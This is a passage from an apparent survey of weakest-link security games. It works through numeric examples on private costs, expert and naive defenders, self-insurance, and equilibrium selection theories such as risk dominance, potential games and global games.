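The two-cost game is enough to produce both results. Full protection is again worth 50, and there are two defenders.

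| Each defender's cost | Average cost | What happens | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 for certain | 30 | Both protect | −30 |
| 20 (probability 3/4) or 60 (1/4) | 30 | Only those at 20 protect | −36.9 |
| 55 for certain | 55 | Nobody protects | −50 |
| 20 or 90 with equal chance | 55 | Only those at 20 protect | −47.5 |

At an average cost of 30, everyone would protect if there were no spread in costs. The spread does harm here because a quarter of defenders drop out, and the 10 that each of the others saves on protection doesn't make up for the extra breaches. If the high cost were rarer but more extreme (120 with probability one tenth, which keeps the average at 30), the average payoff would be −27.5 and the spread would help. At an average cost of 55, nobody would protect without the spread, so the spread can't leave defenders worse off, and it lowers some defenders' costs enough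 for them to protect.

With smooth cost distributions, whether more spread raises or lowers investment depends on which defenders protect. More spread makes very low costs more likely, which helps a low-cost defender who needs a partner with an equally low cost. It also makes very high costs more likely, which hurts a group that relies on members with middling or fairly high costs. Barbieri and Malueg illustrate both cases in their draft with pairs of distributions centred on 0.5.

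Applying the condition to those pairs, with two defenders and the same v(G), shows that the effects can be large. When costs cluster around the middle, narrowing the cluster leads most defenders to raise their level from 0.11 to 0.20. When most defenders have either very low or very high costs, making the split more extreme leads a defender with a cost of 0.1 to raise its level from 0.29 to 0.68.

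### Why every equilibrium is inefficient

In the earlier example with two defenders and F(b) = √b, suppose that A's cost turns out to be 0.04 and B's 0.25. In the best equilibrium, A builds to 0.8 and B to 0.5. Security is 0.5, so the last 0.3 of A's protection adds nothing. If they had known each other's costs, both could have built to 0.75.

| | Costs private | Costs known |
|---|---|---|
| A's level | 0.8 | 0.75 |
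| B's level | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Security | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A's payoff | 0.343 | 0.439 |
| B's payoff | 0.250 | 0.281 |

B also gains, even though it spends more. Its preferred level was already 0.75, and it held back only because A might not have matched it. In equilibrium, every defender provides less than its preferred level unless it has the highest possible cost. The minimum is therefore almost always lower than even the highest-cost defender in the group would like, and everyone would gain from raising it.

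Comparing this outcome with one where everyone's costs are known may seem unfair, since nobody in the game has that information. Economists usually ask instead whether another arrangement could do better when people still know only their own costs and use that knowledge in their own interest.

In this game, a coordinator could ask every defender to report its cost, then have everyone build to the level preferred by whoever reported the highest. A defender gains nothing by lying. If someone else reports the highest cost, a lie either changes nothing or lowers the level below what the liar wants. If the defender's own cost is the highest, the truth gives it exactly its preferred level. With truthful reports, no defender does worse than in any equilibrium of the original game, whatever the costs turn out to be, and some usually do better. In the two-defender example, the average payoff rises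 from 0.167 to 0.222.

The coordinator must be able to make everyone build, which is a strong assumption for independent firms or states. That power may not be necessary, though, because Barbieri and Malueg find that cheap talk can also bring substantial gains if the messages are detailed enough.

### Competing groups

In the game so far, everyone benefits from higher security. That changes when the defenders are teams competing for a prize and each team's performance depends on the lowest effort among its members. *Group contests with private information and the “Weakest Link”* (Barbieri, Kovenock and colleagues, 2019) again finds many equilibria, ranging from one in which each cost type chooses its own effort to one in which all types choose the same effort. If two teams differ only in size, members of the smaller one compete harder. A team whose members tell one another their costs does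 better if the other team's members do not. If both teams share this information, they compete harder and lose everything they had gained, compared with the equilibrium in which each cost type chooses its own effort.

Size has a similar effect in *Private‐information group contests with complementarities* (Barbieri and Topolyan, 2021), where players' private information is how much they value winning rather than what effort costs them. Larger teams hold back more, especially when members' efforts depend heavily on one another, but they may still be more likely to win.

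A different kind of private information can narrow the range of equilibria. *A Max-Min Two-Group Contest with Binary Actions and Incomplete Information* (Bosco, Gilli and Sorrentino, 2024) gives an example with two teams of two, in which effort costs 1 and each player sees the value of the prize with a small private error. A tie splits the prize equally between the teams. If a player's teammate makes an effort, the player's own effort is worth half the prize, because it turns a loss into a tie or a tie into a win. Without errors, effort can therefore be worthwhile once the prize exceeds 2. With errors, a player whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off for making an effort believes there is only a 50% chance that the teammate will make one. The expected gain from effort is then a quarter of the prize, so the cut-off is 4, where that gain equals the cost.

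Barbieri and Malueg's game also has an equilibrium in which nobody ever makes an effort, because no player has a reason to build a dike alone. That equilibrium disappears when players are instead unsure about the cost of effort, and the cost might be so low that some would make the effort whatever the others did. The chance that one player will act anyway gives a teammate some reason to act too. Bosco and colleagues find only one cut-off equilibrium in this case.

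## When do defenders insure or do nothing because others may not protect?

An owner on Anarchia who doubts that the neighbours will build high dikes can accept the risk of a flood, or self-insure by moving the grain up to a loft, instead of building a dike. The games with private costs did not include self-insurance. When defenders can buy it, doubt about the others may lead them to give up on protection altogether.

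### One expert among naive defenders

*Uncertainty in the Weakest-Link Security Game* (Grossklags and Johnson, 2009) models a network with one expert and n − 1 naive defenders. A naive defender behaves as if its own protection were all that mattered. Someone who repairs a computer that has stopped working but ignores one that is quietly sending spam to strangers is naive in this sense. The expert knows that everyone's security depends on the least protected member.

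Each defender has its own attack probability p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probabilities differ because attackers find some targets more attractive. *When Information Improves Information Security* (Grossklags, Johnson and Christin, 2009) compares a computer that holds payroll data with an old machine under an intern's desk. After picking a target, the attacker looks for the least protected point in the network around it, so the target loses L unless every defender has protected.

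A defender either buys full protection for b, buys full self-insurance for d, or does nothing. If self-insurance is cheaper than protection, no naive defender protects, so the expert has no reason to protect either. Everyone then insures if pL is above d and does nothing otherwise.

Now suppose that protection is cheaper. A naive defender protects whenever pL is at least b, which has probability 1 − b/L. The expert knows this rule but not the others' attack probabilities. From the expert's point of view, the chance that all the others protect is

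q = (1 − b/L)ⁿ⁻¹.

Leaving out starting wealth, the expert's expected payoffs are:

- −pL for doing nothing
- −d for self-insurance
- −b − pL(1 − q) for protection.

Comparing the three options in pairs gives three cut-offs for p. Protection beats doing nothing if p is above b/(Lq). Self-insurance beats protection if p is above (d − b)/(L(1 − q)), and it beats doing nothing if p is above d/L.

Protection may be worse than the alternatives at every attack probability. It compares best with them when the attack probability p is d/L, where doing nothing and self-insurance both cost d. Protection then costs b + d(1 − q), which is less than d only if d is above b/q. If self-insurance costs less than b/q, the expert does nothing at low attack probabilities, insures at high ones, and never protects.

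Suppose there are four defenders, with L = 100, b = 20 and d = 50. Each naive defender protects with probability 0.8, so q is 0.8³, or about 0.51, and b/q is about 39. Self-insurance costs more than b/q, so the expert sometimes protects.

| Expert's attack probability | Do nothing | Self-insure | Protect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −30 | −50 | −34.6 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | −50 | −50 | −44.4 | Protect |
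| 0.8 | −80 | −50 | −59.0 | Self-insure |

The expert protects only if its attack probability is between 0.39 and 0.61. Above that range it insures, even though it has the most to gain from a secure network. Backups always work, but protection fails about half the time because someone else has not protected, and these failures matter more as attacks become more likely. The expert must also pay the full 20 before learning whether the money was wasted.

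The expert's caution also affects the other defenders. If all four defenders are naive, the probability that they all protect is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. Replacing one of them with the expert lowers this to 0.11. Grossklags and colleagues show that, at the same attack probability, the expert never protects when a naive defender would not. Replacing a naive defender with an expert therefore cannot make this network safer.

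### What the missing information is worth

If the expert learns everyone's attack probability, it can work out whether the others will protect. If all of them will, it protects whenever its own attack probability is above 0.2. If any of them won't, it does nothing when its own attack probability is below 0.5 and insures when it is above 0.5.

This information can't hurt the expert, because the naive defenders don't react to what the expert knows. (When everyone can react, information can leave a group worse off.) The expert's benefit depends on the price of self-insurance. The table shows averages over all attack probabilities for the same four defenders, with L = 100 and b = 20.

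| Cost of self-insurance | Naive defender among naive defenders | Expert without the information | Expert with the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −13.9 | −13.9 | −13.9 |
| 25 | −41.4 | −21.9 | −19.9 |
| 50 | −41.4 | −36.9 | −27.5 |
| 80 | −41.4 | −40.5 | −32.6 |

Whether a defender loses more by lacking the information or by not understanding the weakest-link rule depends on the price of self-insurance, such as backups. When self-insurance costs 15, everyone relies on it and the information is useless. At 25, the expert gains only 2 from the information, but understanding the rule is worth almost 20. A naive defender never considers self-insurance when protection is cheaper, so it keeps paying for protection that often fails. At 80, an expert without the information never buys self-insurance, whatever the attack probability, and does hardly better than a naive defender.

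Grossklags and Johnson define the value of information as the expert's gain from it divided by the expert's payoff without it. They find that this value is at most about 18%, which occurs with four defenders, and that the maximum falls to about 11% as the network grows.

These percentages depend on the assumed starting wealth, because the payoff in the ratio includes it. Grossklags and Johnson set it equal to L, so an unprotected defender can lose everything it has. With four defenders and L = 100, the peak is near b = 25 and d = 76, where the information raises the expert's expected final wealth from 53.9 to 63.5, a gain of 9.6, or 18%. An expert starting with 200 would make the same choices and gain the same 9.6, but the value of information would be 6%.

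The large-network figure is also easy to misread, because it uses whichever b and d maximize the value at each network size. If costs stay fixed, the information soon becomes almost worthless as the network grows. With b = 20 and d = 50, it is worth 9.4 to the expert in a group of four, 2.6 in a group of ten and 0.1 in a group of 25. In the largest group, the chance that all 24 naive defenders protect is about 0.5%, so the expert can assume that at least one won't. For the information to matter there, protection has to cost only around 2% of the loss.

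### Three measures of the price of uncertainty

Grossklags, Johnson and Christin (2009), in *The Price of Uncertainty in Security Games*, compare three ways to measure what the expert loses by not knowing the others' attack probabilities. Each measure uses the values of b and d at which it shows the greatest loss.

- The difference measure subtracts the expert's payoff without the information from its payoff with it.
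- The payoff ratio divides the payoff with the information by the payoff without it, with starting wealth equal to L.
- The cost ratio makes the same division with starting wealth at zero, so it compares expected costs. A ratio near zero means that the information removes almost all of the cost.

| Measure | Value at n = 4, L = 100, b = 25, d = 76 | Worst case as the network grows |
|---|---|---|
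| Difference | 9.6 | Stays at roughly a tenth of L |
| Payoff ratio | 1.18 | Peaks at four defenders, then levels off near 1.11 |
| Cost ratio | 0.79 | Falls towards zero |

The measures give different results for large networks. The cost ratio shows uncertainty becoming more and more serious as defenders join. The payoff ratio shows it becoming less serious after the fourth defender, and the difference measure shows little change. Doubling the loss L, along with b and d, doubles the difference but leaves both ratios the same.

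The cost ratio is misleading because it is most extreme when the information saves the expert almost nothing. With 25 defenders, a possible loss of L = 100, b = 0.01 and d = 0.25, the information cuts the expert's expected cost from 0.13 to 0.011, a ratio of 0.08, but the saving is only 0.12. Grossklags and colleagues reject the cost ratio for this reason.

They also conclude that information matters less as networks grow. This is true under total effort and best shot. Under best shot with L = 100, the largest possible difference is 1.7 for four defenders and 0.04 for 25. But under the weakest-link rule, their own difference measure stays roughly constant. They describe the weakest-link payoff ratio as falling towards its minimum of 1, but the values they plot level off near 1.11.

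The difference is the most useful of the three measures for a defender deciding whether to pay for information about the others, because the defender can compare it directly with the price. The worst case is only an upper limit, so the information may be worth far less at the defender's actual costs.

### When several defenders are experts

A lone expert can predict what naive defenders will do because they follow a fixed rule. When there are two experts, each has to predict the other, who is also trying to predict them. *Are Security Experts Useful?* (Johnson, Grossklags and colleagues, 2010) studies this case with k experts among n defenders.

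Each defender's expected loss pL is now equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and only that defender knows it. Protection costs every defender the same amount b, and self-insurance is not available for now. Naive defenders protect if their expected loss is at least b, so each protects with probability 1 − b.

Suppose every expert protects if its expected loss is at least some cut-off γ, which has probability 1 − γ. For any one expert, the chance that all the others protect is (1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. An expert whose expected loss is exactly γ must be indifferent between protecting and not protecting, so γ times that chance equals b. Rearranging gives

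γ(1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ = b / (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

With two experts, no naive defenders and b = 0.2, this becomes γ(1 − γ) = 0.2, so γ is about 0.276. An expert who is sure that the other will protect also protects if their own expected loss is above 0.2. But the other's expected loss is below 0.2 a fifth of the time, so the other protects only four fifths of the time, and the first expert needs an expected loss of at least 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The other expert reasons the same way and protects only three quarters of the time, which raises the first expert's cut-off to 0.267. Repeating this reasoning raises the cut-off by smaller and smaller amounts, and it converges to about 0.276.

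The probability that both experts protect is then 0.72², or about 0.52. If they knew each other's losses, both would protect whenever both losses were above 0.2, which happens with probability 0.64.

The equation has a second solution at 0.72, where the probability that both protect is only 0.08. Johnson and colleagues use the lower solution, 0.28, which is better for the experts and more stable. If both experts start with a cut-off of 0.7 and keep adjusting to each other, they move to 0.67, 0.6, 0.5 and eventually 0.28. If they start at 0.75, they move to 0.8 and then to 1, where neither protects. As in the earlier games, this is also an equilibrium.

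Two naive defenders do better than two experts with private losses. The last column of the table adds each defender's average spending on protection to its average loss from attacks.

| Two defenders, b = 0.2 | Chance that both protect | Average spending | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.64 | 0.160 | 0.276 |
| Experts, losses private | 0.52 | 0.145 | 0.311 |
| Experts, losses known | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.244 |
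| Experts who pool their money, losses known | 0.92 | 0.184 | 0.195 |

A naive defender with an expected loss of 0.22 protects, even though doing so leaves it slightly worse off on average. This benefits the other defender, who may have much more to lose. An expert with the same expected loss does not protect, which makes the other expert less willing to protect.

The last row is the cooperative case in Johnson and colleagues' paper. The experts protect everyone whenever their combined expected losses exceed the combined cost of protection, and each pays in proportion to its own expected loss. An expert with little at stake then no longer keeps the other from protecting.

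### The highest cost that experts can sustain

If every defender is an expert, the equation becomes γ(1 − γ)ⁿ⁻¹ = b. The left side is zero when γ is 0 or 1 and is highest when γ = 1/n. Substituting that value shows that the equation has a solution only if

b ≤ (n − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ / nⁿ.

At any higher cost, no expert protects, however much it stands to lose.

| Experts | Highest b with any protection | Chance that all protect at that b | Same chance if losses were known |
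|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

Twelve experts with an average expected loss of 0.5 leave the network unprotected if protection costs 0.04 each. Just below the highest cost at which they would protect, there is about a one-third chance that all twelve do so and the network is secure. A small rise in cost then reduces that chance to zero. Johnson and colleagues also found this abrupt end to protection in their calculations for mixed groups.

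The collapse resembles the one in the three-defender game with private costs, except that the defenders who would never protect are those with almost nothing to lose rather than those with very high costs.

### Do more experts make the network safer?

Johnson and colleagues conclude that adding selfish experts never makes the network safer when losses are private. For six defenders with b = 0.05, their equation gives the following chances that everyone protects.

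| Experts among six defenders | Chance that all protect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.735 |
| 1 | 0.724 |
| 2 | 0.711 |
| 3 | 0.696 |
| 4 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 0.659 |
| 6 | 0.634 |

(The paper describes the results for one and two experts as identical, but the equation gives a small drop.)

At this cost, each extra expert only modestly lowers the chance that all defenders protect. But at b = 0.07, that chance is 0.45 with five experts and one naive defender, and it falls to zero if the last naive defender becomes an expert, because 0.07 is above the highest cost at which six experts would all protect.

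Under best shot, the experts instead hold back because they rely on the naive defenders to protect. With six defenders and b = 0.5, the chance that somebody protects is therefore 0.98 if all are naive and 0.5 if five are experts. Under total effort, an expert protects only if its expected loss is at least n times b, as in the game with known costs. With six defenders and b = 0.05, an expert protects with probability 0.7 and a naive defender with probability 0.95.

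If the experts know everyone's losses, the number of experts doesn't affect whether everyone protects under the weakest-link rule. Six experts all protect exactly when all six losses are above b, and so do six naive defenders. The only difference is that the experts save money, because they don't pay for protection when someone else will go unprotected.

These results depend heavily on what "naive" means. A naive defender in this model estimates its own risk correctly. Its only mistake is to assume that its own protection is enough, which happens to help the group. If two naive defenders also underestimated their expected losses by half, then with b = 0.2 each would protect only if its true expected loss were at least 0.4. The chance that both protect would be 0.36, compared with 0.52 for two experts who know their own losses.

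The model also gives experts no practical advantage, though they can probably protect a system more cheaply. If expertise lowered b from 0.2 to 0.15, two experts would both protect with probability 0.67, slightly more than the 0.64 for two naive defenders who pay 0.2. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a strict division into experts and naive users is crude. Their result suggests that understanding the weakest-link rule can reduce protection, but it doesn't imply that security training is harmful overall.

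### When experts can also insure

Self-insurance makes protection among experts much more fragile because those with high expected losses, whom the others could previously count on to protect, now insure instead. As with the lone expert, those with low expected losses do nothing and those in the middle protect.

In the earlier example with b = 0.2, each of the two experts protects when their expected loss is above 0.28. If they can also buy self-insurance for 0.45, an expert with an expected loss above 0.90 prefers it, even though it costs more than twice as much as protection, because the other expert fails to protect 28% of the time.

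Each expert therefore protects only if its expected loss is between 0.28 and 0.90, which has probability 0.63. Protection is less reliable when the other expert protects only with that probability, so the range narrows to between 0.32 and 0.67, which has probability 0.35. At the next step, protection beats doing nothing only if the expected loss is above 0.57, and it beats self-insurance only if the loss is below 0.39. No expected loss satisfies both conditions, so neither expert protects.

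In this example, protection survives only if self-insurance costs at least 0.48. Johnson and colleagues give the general equations for the two limits and conclude that self-insurance can destroy a protection equilibrium even when protection is cheap and self-insurance fairly expensive. The effect is stronger in larger groups. For twelve experts who all follow the same plan, with a protection cost of b = 0.03, protection collapses if self-insurance costs less than about 0.51, or 17 times the cost of protection.

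## Why can coordination fail even when all costs are known?

Suppose ten identical defenders know one another's costs and losses, and full protection costs half the expected loss it prevents. A defender who protects gets that benefit only if the other nine protect too. If each of them does so independently with probability q, protecting pays only if

q⁹ ≥ 0.5,

so q must be at least 0.93. Being 90% sure of each of the others is not enough.

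| Number of others | Needed q if protection costs half of what it saves | Needed q if it costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| 49 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The other nine face the same calculation, so a defender also has to consider how confident they are. If it thinks each of them is only 90% sure of the rest, it should expect none of them to protect. *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games* (Yi, 1999) makes this point about the highest level of effort. Choosing that level is rational only if it seems so obviously right that everyone else will probably find it obvious too, and expect the same of everyone.

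When q is exactly 0.93, each defender is indifferent between protecting and not protecting, so it is also a Nash equilibrium for all ten to protect with that probability. But this equilibrium is a poor prediction. If the cost rises from 50% to 80% of the benefit, q has to rise to 0.98 to keep defenders indifferent, so they would protect more often when protection is more expensive. Goeree and Holt (2005) call this property perverse in *An experimental study of costly coordination*.

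The figure of 0.93 also depends on the others choosing independently. If a defender expects the other nine to all do the same thing, perhaps because they share a consultant, a 50% chance that they protect is enough to justify protecting, and the same would be true with 49 others. Theories of which equilibrium a group will play differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about how the others' choices are related.

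### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Write a for pL, the expected loss that full protection prevents. Apart from a constant, the straight-line payoff is then

a · min(e₁, ..., eₙ) − b · eᵢ.

As before, every shared level from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium if a is greater than b. In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways to choose among equilibria.

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player is better off in it. Full protection therefore payoff-dominates every lower level whenever a exceeds b, however large the group. Ganslandt (1997), in *Multi-Market Competition and Coordination in Games*, explains that Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority in games where players' interests coincide. Hirshleifer and Varian also expected defenders to reach the best equilibrium, but this assumes a confidence in others that the ten defenders may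 lack.

Risk dominance depends on how much a player loses by guessing wrong. Suppose defenders A and B can each protect fully or not at all. If A protects and B doesn't, A wastes the cost b. If B protects and A doesn't, A misses out on the benefit a minus the cost, or a − b. Full protection risk-dominates no protection if the second loss is larger, that is, if a > 2b. Equivalently, a defender who thinks the other has a 50% chance of protecting must do better by protecting. In the two-player game from earlier, with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the two losses are equal, so neither outcome risk-dominates the other.

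If A and B have different costs, the test multiplies their losses from guessing wrong at each equilibrium and compares the two products. Full protection passes if (a − b_A)(a − b_B) > b_A · b_B, which simplifies to a > b_A + b_B. With a = 100, it passes at costs of 20 and 70 but fails at 20 and 90, even though both defenders would still gain from protecting together.

For larger groups, Ganslandt works through Harsanyi and Selten's procedure. Each defender starts by imagining that the others will act as a bloc, all protecting with some probability z and all doing nothing otherwise. It protects if z is above b/a. Nobody else knows its z, which could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal chance, so the others expect it to protect with probability 1 − b/a. Full protection is then risk-dominant if it is the best response to n − 1 others who each protect independently with that probability:

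a(1 − b/a)ⁿ⁻¹ > b.

With ten defenders and a = 100, this holds if b is below about 17.6. The procedure is somewhat arbitrary because defenders first treat the others as a single bloc and then as independent players. Ganslandt calls such thought processes "more or less ad hoc".

### The potential

Ganslandt also discusses an approach based on work by Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, who published a general theory of potential games in 1996. A potential is a single function for the whole group. Whenever one defender alone changes its protection, the potential changes by exactly as much as that defender's payoff. For the weakest-link game, it is

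P = a · min(e₁, ..., eₙ) − b · (e₁ + ... + eₙ).

If only defender i changes its protection, the others' spending stays the same, so P changes by a times the change in the minimum, minus b times the change in eᵢ. Defender i's payoff changes by the same amount.

The potential can be at its maximum only when all levels are equal, since any protection above the minimum is wasted. At a shared level e, it is

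P = (a − nb)e.

When all n defenders choose the same protection level e, the potential rises with e if a is greater than nb, so it is highest at full protection. If a is less than nb, the potential falls with e and is highest at no protection. With a = 10 and b = 2, it is highest at full protection for groups of up to four and at no protection for groups of six or more. With five defenders, it is the same at every shared level.

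The potential differs from the group's total payoff, which is n(a − b)e when all defenders choose the same level e and is always highest at full protection here. Both include everyone's costs, but the total counts the benefit once for each defender, while the potential counts it only once. Defenders have no reason to care about the potential, and the best argument for using it to predict their choices comes from models in which they make small mistakes.

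### Small errors

Carlsson and Ganslandt (1998), in *Noisy Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, assume that each player aims at an effort level but ends up slightly above or below it, with errors that are independent and average zero. In a security setting, a firm might order every machine patched, but a few miss the update.

Suppose all n defenders aim at the same level, and one considers aiming a little higher. It pays b per unit for certain, but it raises the minimum only if it would otherwise have ended up lowest, which has probability 1/n if the errors follow the same distribution. Aiming higher therefore pays only if

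a/n > b.

If a is greater than nb, each defender wants to aim slightly above the others, which pushes the group to full protection. If a is less than nb, each wants to aim slightly below the others, and protection falls to zero. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so even tiny errors are enough to select an equilibrium, always the one with the highest potential.

Errors matter this much because they bring back free riding. With errors, a defender in a group of ten who cuts back a little has only a 10% chance of being the one who determines the minimum. Grossklags and colleagues found the same condition under total effort. Ganslandt compares it to the economist Bengt Holmström's result that team members have an incentive to slack when nobody can tell who was at fault.

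The result doesn't require defenders to expect an equilibrium in advance. Carlsson and Ganslandt rule out any choice that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, then repeat this with the choices that remain. As the errors shrink, only one level remains. However, defenders must understand the errors and trust one another to reason this way.

With a curved benefit, the selected level can lie between zero and the best equilibrium. If S(e) = 2e − e² again, with a = 100 and b = 20 for everyone, the best equilibrium is 0.9 at every group size, which is also the social optimum. Small errors select the level at which a · S′(e) = nb.

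| Defenders | Best equilibrium | Risk-dominant level | Level selected by small errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0 |

### Errors that are rarer when they cost more

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, use a different model of errors, in which mistakes are less likely the more they reduce the defender's expected payoff. A defender chooses each level e with a probability density proportional to exp(u(e)/μ), where u(e) is its expected payoff and μ measures the noise. All levels are about equally likely when μ is very large, and the defender almost always chooses the best level when μ is close to zero.

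This is a form of quantal response equilibrium, in which players' beliefs match the error-prone choices those beliefs lead to (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018, *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*). Defenders therefore expect others to make mistakes and allow for them.

Let f(e) be the density of a defender's choices and F(e) the probability that it chooses a level below e. An extra unit at e raises the minimum only if all the others are above e, so

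μ · f′(e) / f(e) = a(1 − F(e))ⁿ⁻¹ − b.

Multiplying both sides by f(e) and integrating from 0 to 1 gives

μ · (f(1) − f(0)) = a/n − b.

Choices near full protection are therefore more common than choices near zero exactly when b is less than a/n. As before, the 1/n is the chance that a given defender among the n makes the lowest choice.

Anderson and colleagues show that this game has only one such equilibrium for a given amount of noise. Protection falls as its cost or the number of defenders rises, although neither change affects the set of Nash equilibria as long as b stays below a. As μ shrinks to zero, choices concentrate on the level with the highest potential.

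A group could reach this outcome without calculating it. *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2004) models players who keep adjusting their choices towards higher expected payoffs, faster where the gain is steeper, while random shocks push them off course. In games with a potential, this process settles where the expected potential plus μ times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the choices are, is at a maximum. Although each player pursues only its own payoff, together they tend to raise the potential.

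Yi points out that this kind of selection can fail when players have only a few levels to choose from, because low noise can then leave several equilibria. Suppose two defenders can protect only fully or not at all, with a = 10, b = 4 and μ = 1. In one equilibrium each protects 99.7% of the time, and in another each protects 2.2% of the time. Small errors can move a group from one level to the next when protection varies continuously, but they can't move it all the way from no protection to full protection in one step.

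The other limit concerns the cost of overshooting the minimum, which in Yi's model grows with the square of the distance. As errors vanish, that model selects the highest level for groups of any size. Going slightly above the others costs almost nothing but still has a 1/n chance of raising the minimum. The straight-line cost seems closer to most security spending, because a firm pays the full price even for the first unit it wastes.

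### Slightly different estimates of the same cost

Players' errors in judging the situation can also determine which equilibrium they reach. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) defines a global game as a game where chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with some noise. It shows that, in games with two players and two choices each, players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the noise approaches zero.

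Suppose two defenders can each protect fully or not at all, with a = 100. They have the same cost b, which could be anything from −20 to 120, and each estimates it with a small independent error. (A negative cost means that protection pays for itself, for example through a large discount on insurance premiums.)

A defender whose cost estimate is clearly negative protects whatever the other does. If a defender's estimate is just above that range, the other's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so the other protects with a probability of at least about one half. Protecting is then worth at least 50, far more than it costs, so this defender protects too. The same argument applies to successively higher estimates until the cost reaches 50.

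Similar reasoning applies to high estimates. A defender whose estimate is clearly above 100 never protects. One whose estimate is just below that range expects the other to protect with a probability of at most one half, so it doesn't protect either. The same argument then applies to successively lower estimates, down to 50. Each defender therefore protects if its estimate is below 50 and doesn't if it is above 50.

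If the true cost is 60 and no estimate is off by more than 1, both defenders know protecting together would leave each about 40 better off, yet neither protects. Neither thinks the cost might be above 100, but each is unsure what the other thinks, what the other thinks it thinks, and so on. This chain of doubts eventually reaches estimates at which nobody would protect.

With n defenders, one whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. The chance that all the others have lower estimates and protect is therefore 1/n, so the cut-off is a/n. With ten defenders and a = 100, they protect only if the cost is below 10. *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* derives the same belief, that any proportion of the others is equally likely to invest, without assuming a particular form of noise. Players in that model choose how much to learn,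 but they can't perfectly distinguish situations that are arbitrarily close together.

The argument is less clear-cut when defenders can choose among several levels of protection. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, show that for any number of players and choices, only one plan for each player survives as the noise vanishes, but which plan survives may depend on the details of the noise. The argument also requires some chance that protection is worth its cost.

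It also matters that everyone is estimating the same cost. Suppose instead that each defender draws its own cost independently from the range 59 to 61 and knows it exactly. Everyone knows that nobody's cost is above 61, so full protection is still an equilibrium, and so is no protection. Asheim and Yoo (2007), in *Coordinating under incomplete information*, prove that small, independent differences of this kind leave the whole range of equilibrium payoffs in place. In a global game, by contrast, a defender with a high estimate has reason to think that the others' estimates are high too.

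Carlsson and Ganslandt suggested that the errors in their model might represent imperfect information about how productive each player's effort is. Asheim and Yoo advise caution about such interpretations. Uncertainty about what others' protection costs them has a different effect from uncertainty about how much protection they will end up with.

### Ambiguity

A defender may have no definite probability for what the others will do, which economists call ambiguity. Eichberger and Kelsey (2002), in *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, study its effect in games where each player benefits from the others' efforts. Efforts are complements if more effort by one player makes effort more worthwhile for another, as under the weakest-link rule.

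When efforts are complements, aversion to ambiguity lowers the effort that players make in equilibrium, as Eichberger and Kelsey explain in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (2006). When they are substitutes, it raises effort, because a player who fears that others will contribute little does more. (The abstract of the 2002 paper states the two directions the other way round, but it also says that uncertainty increases donations to a public good, which fits the later account.)

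A simple way to represent ambiguity is to have a defender give weight 1 − δ to its best guess about the others and weight δ to the worst case, in which someone doesn't protect at all. If its best guess is that everyone else will protect fully, protecting pays only if

(1 − δ)a > b.

When b is half of a, full protection is no longer an equilibrium if δ is above 0.5. With the earlier curved benefit (a = 100 and b = 20), the highest equilibrium falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when δ is 0.5, and to 0.5 when δ is 0.8. When δ is 0.9, the only equilibrium is zero protection.

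The 2006 paper also allows for optimism, where a defender gives some weight to the best case, in which everyone else protects fully. If that weight is greater than b/a, the defender gains by exceeding any lower level that the others seem likely to choose, so full protection is the only equilibrium. Strong pessimism has the opposite effect and rules out high levels. With only a little optimism or pessimism, every level remains an equilibrium in the straight-line game, so ambiguity alone may not determine which level the group chooses.

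### What each theory assumes about the others

The table gives the highest cost at which each approach favours full protection when a = 100 and benefits are linear. For global games, the choice is between full protection and none.

| Approach | What a defender believes about the others | Two defenders | Ten defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | They will choose the equilibrium that everyone prefers | 100 | 100 |
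| Risk dominance | Each protects independently with probability 1 − b/a | 50 | 17.6 |
| Small errors | They aim at the same level and make independent errors | 50 | 10 |
| Global games | Any number of them is equally likely to protect | 50 | 10 |

The table omits ambiguity because ambiguity changes which levels are equilibria but doesn't necessarily select one. In the simple version with pessimism, full protection remains possible at costs up to 100(1 − δ), regardless of group size. In practice, δ may well be higher in a large group because a defender knows less about most of the members.

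For two defenders, every approach except payoff dominance gives the same answer. In larger groups, risk dominance favours protection more than small errors or global games do. If the cost is 15, for example, ten defenders protect fully under risk dominance and not at all under the other two. Ganslandt points out that the best-known experiments can't settle this disagreement because their large groups faced costs of either zero or half the benefit, where the theories make the same predictions.

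The disagreement with payoff dominance matters more in practice. If ten defenders face a cost of 50, lowering it to 5 doesn't change the set of equilibria, and payoff dominance predicts full protection either way. The other three approaches predict that the group goes from no protection to full protection.

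## What have weakest-link experiments found?

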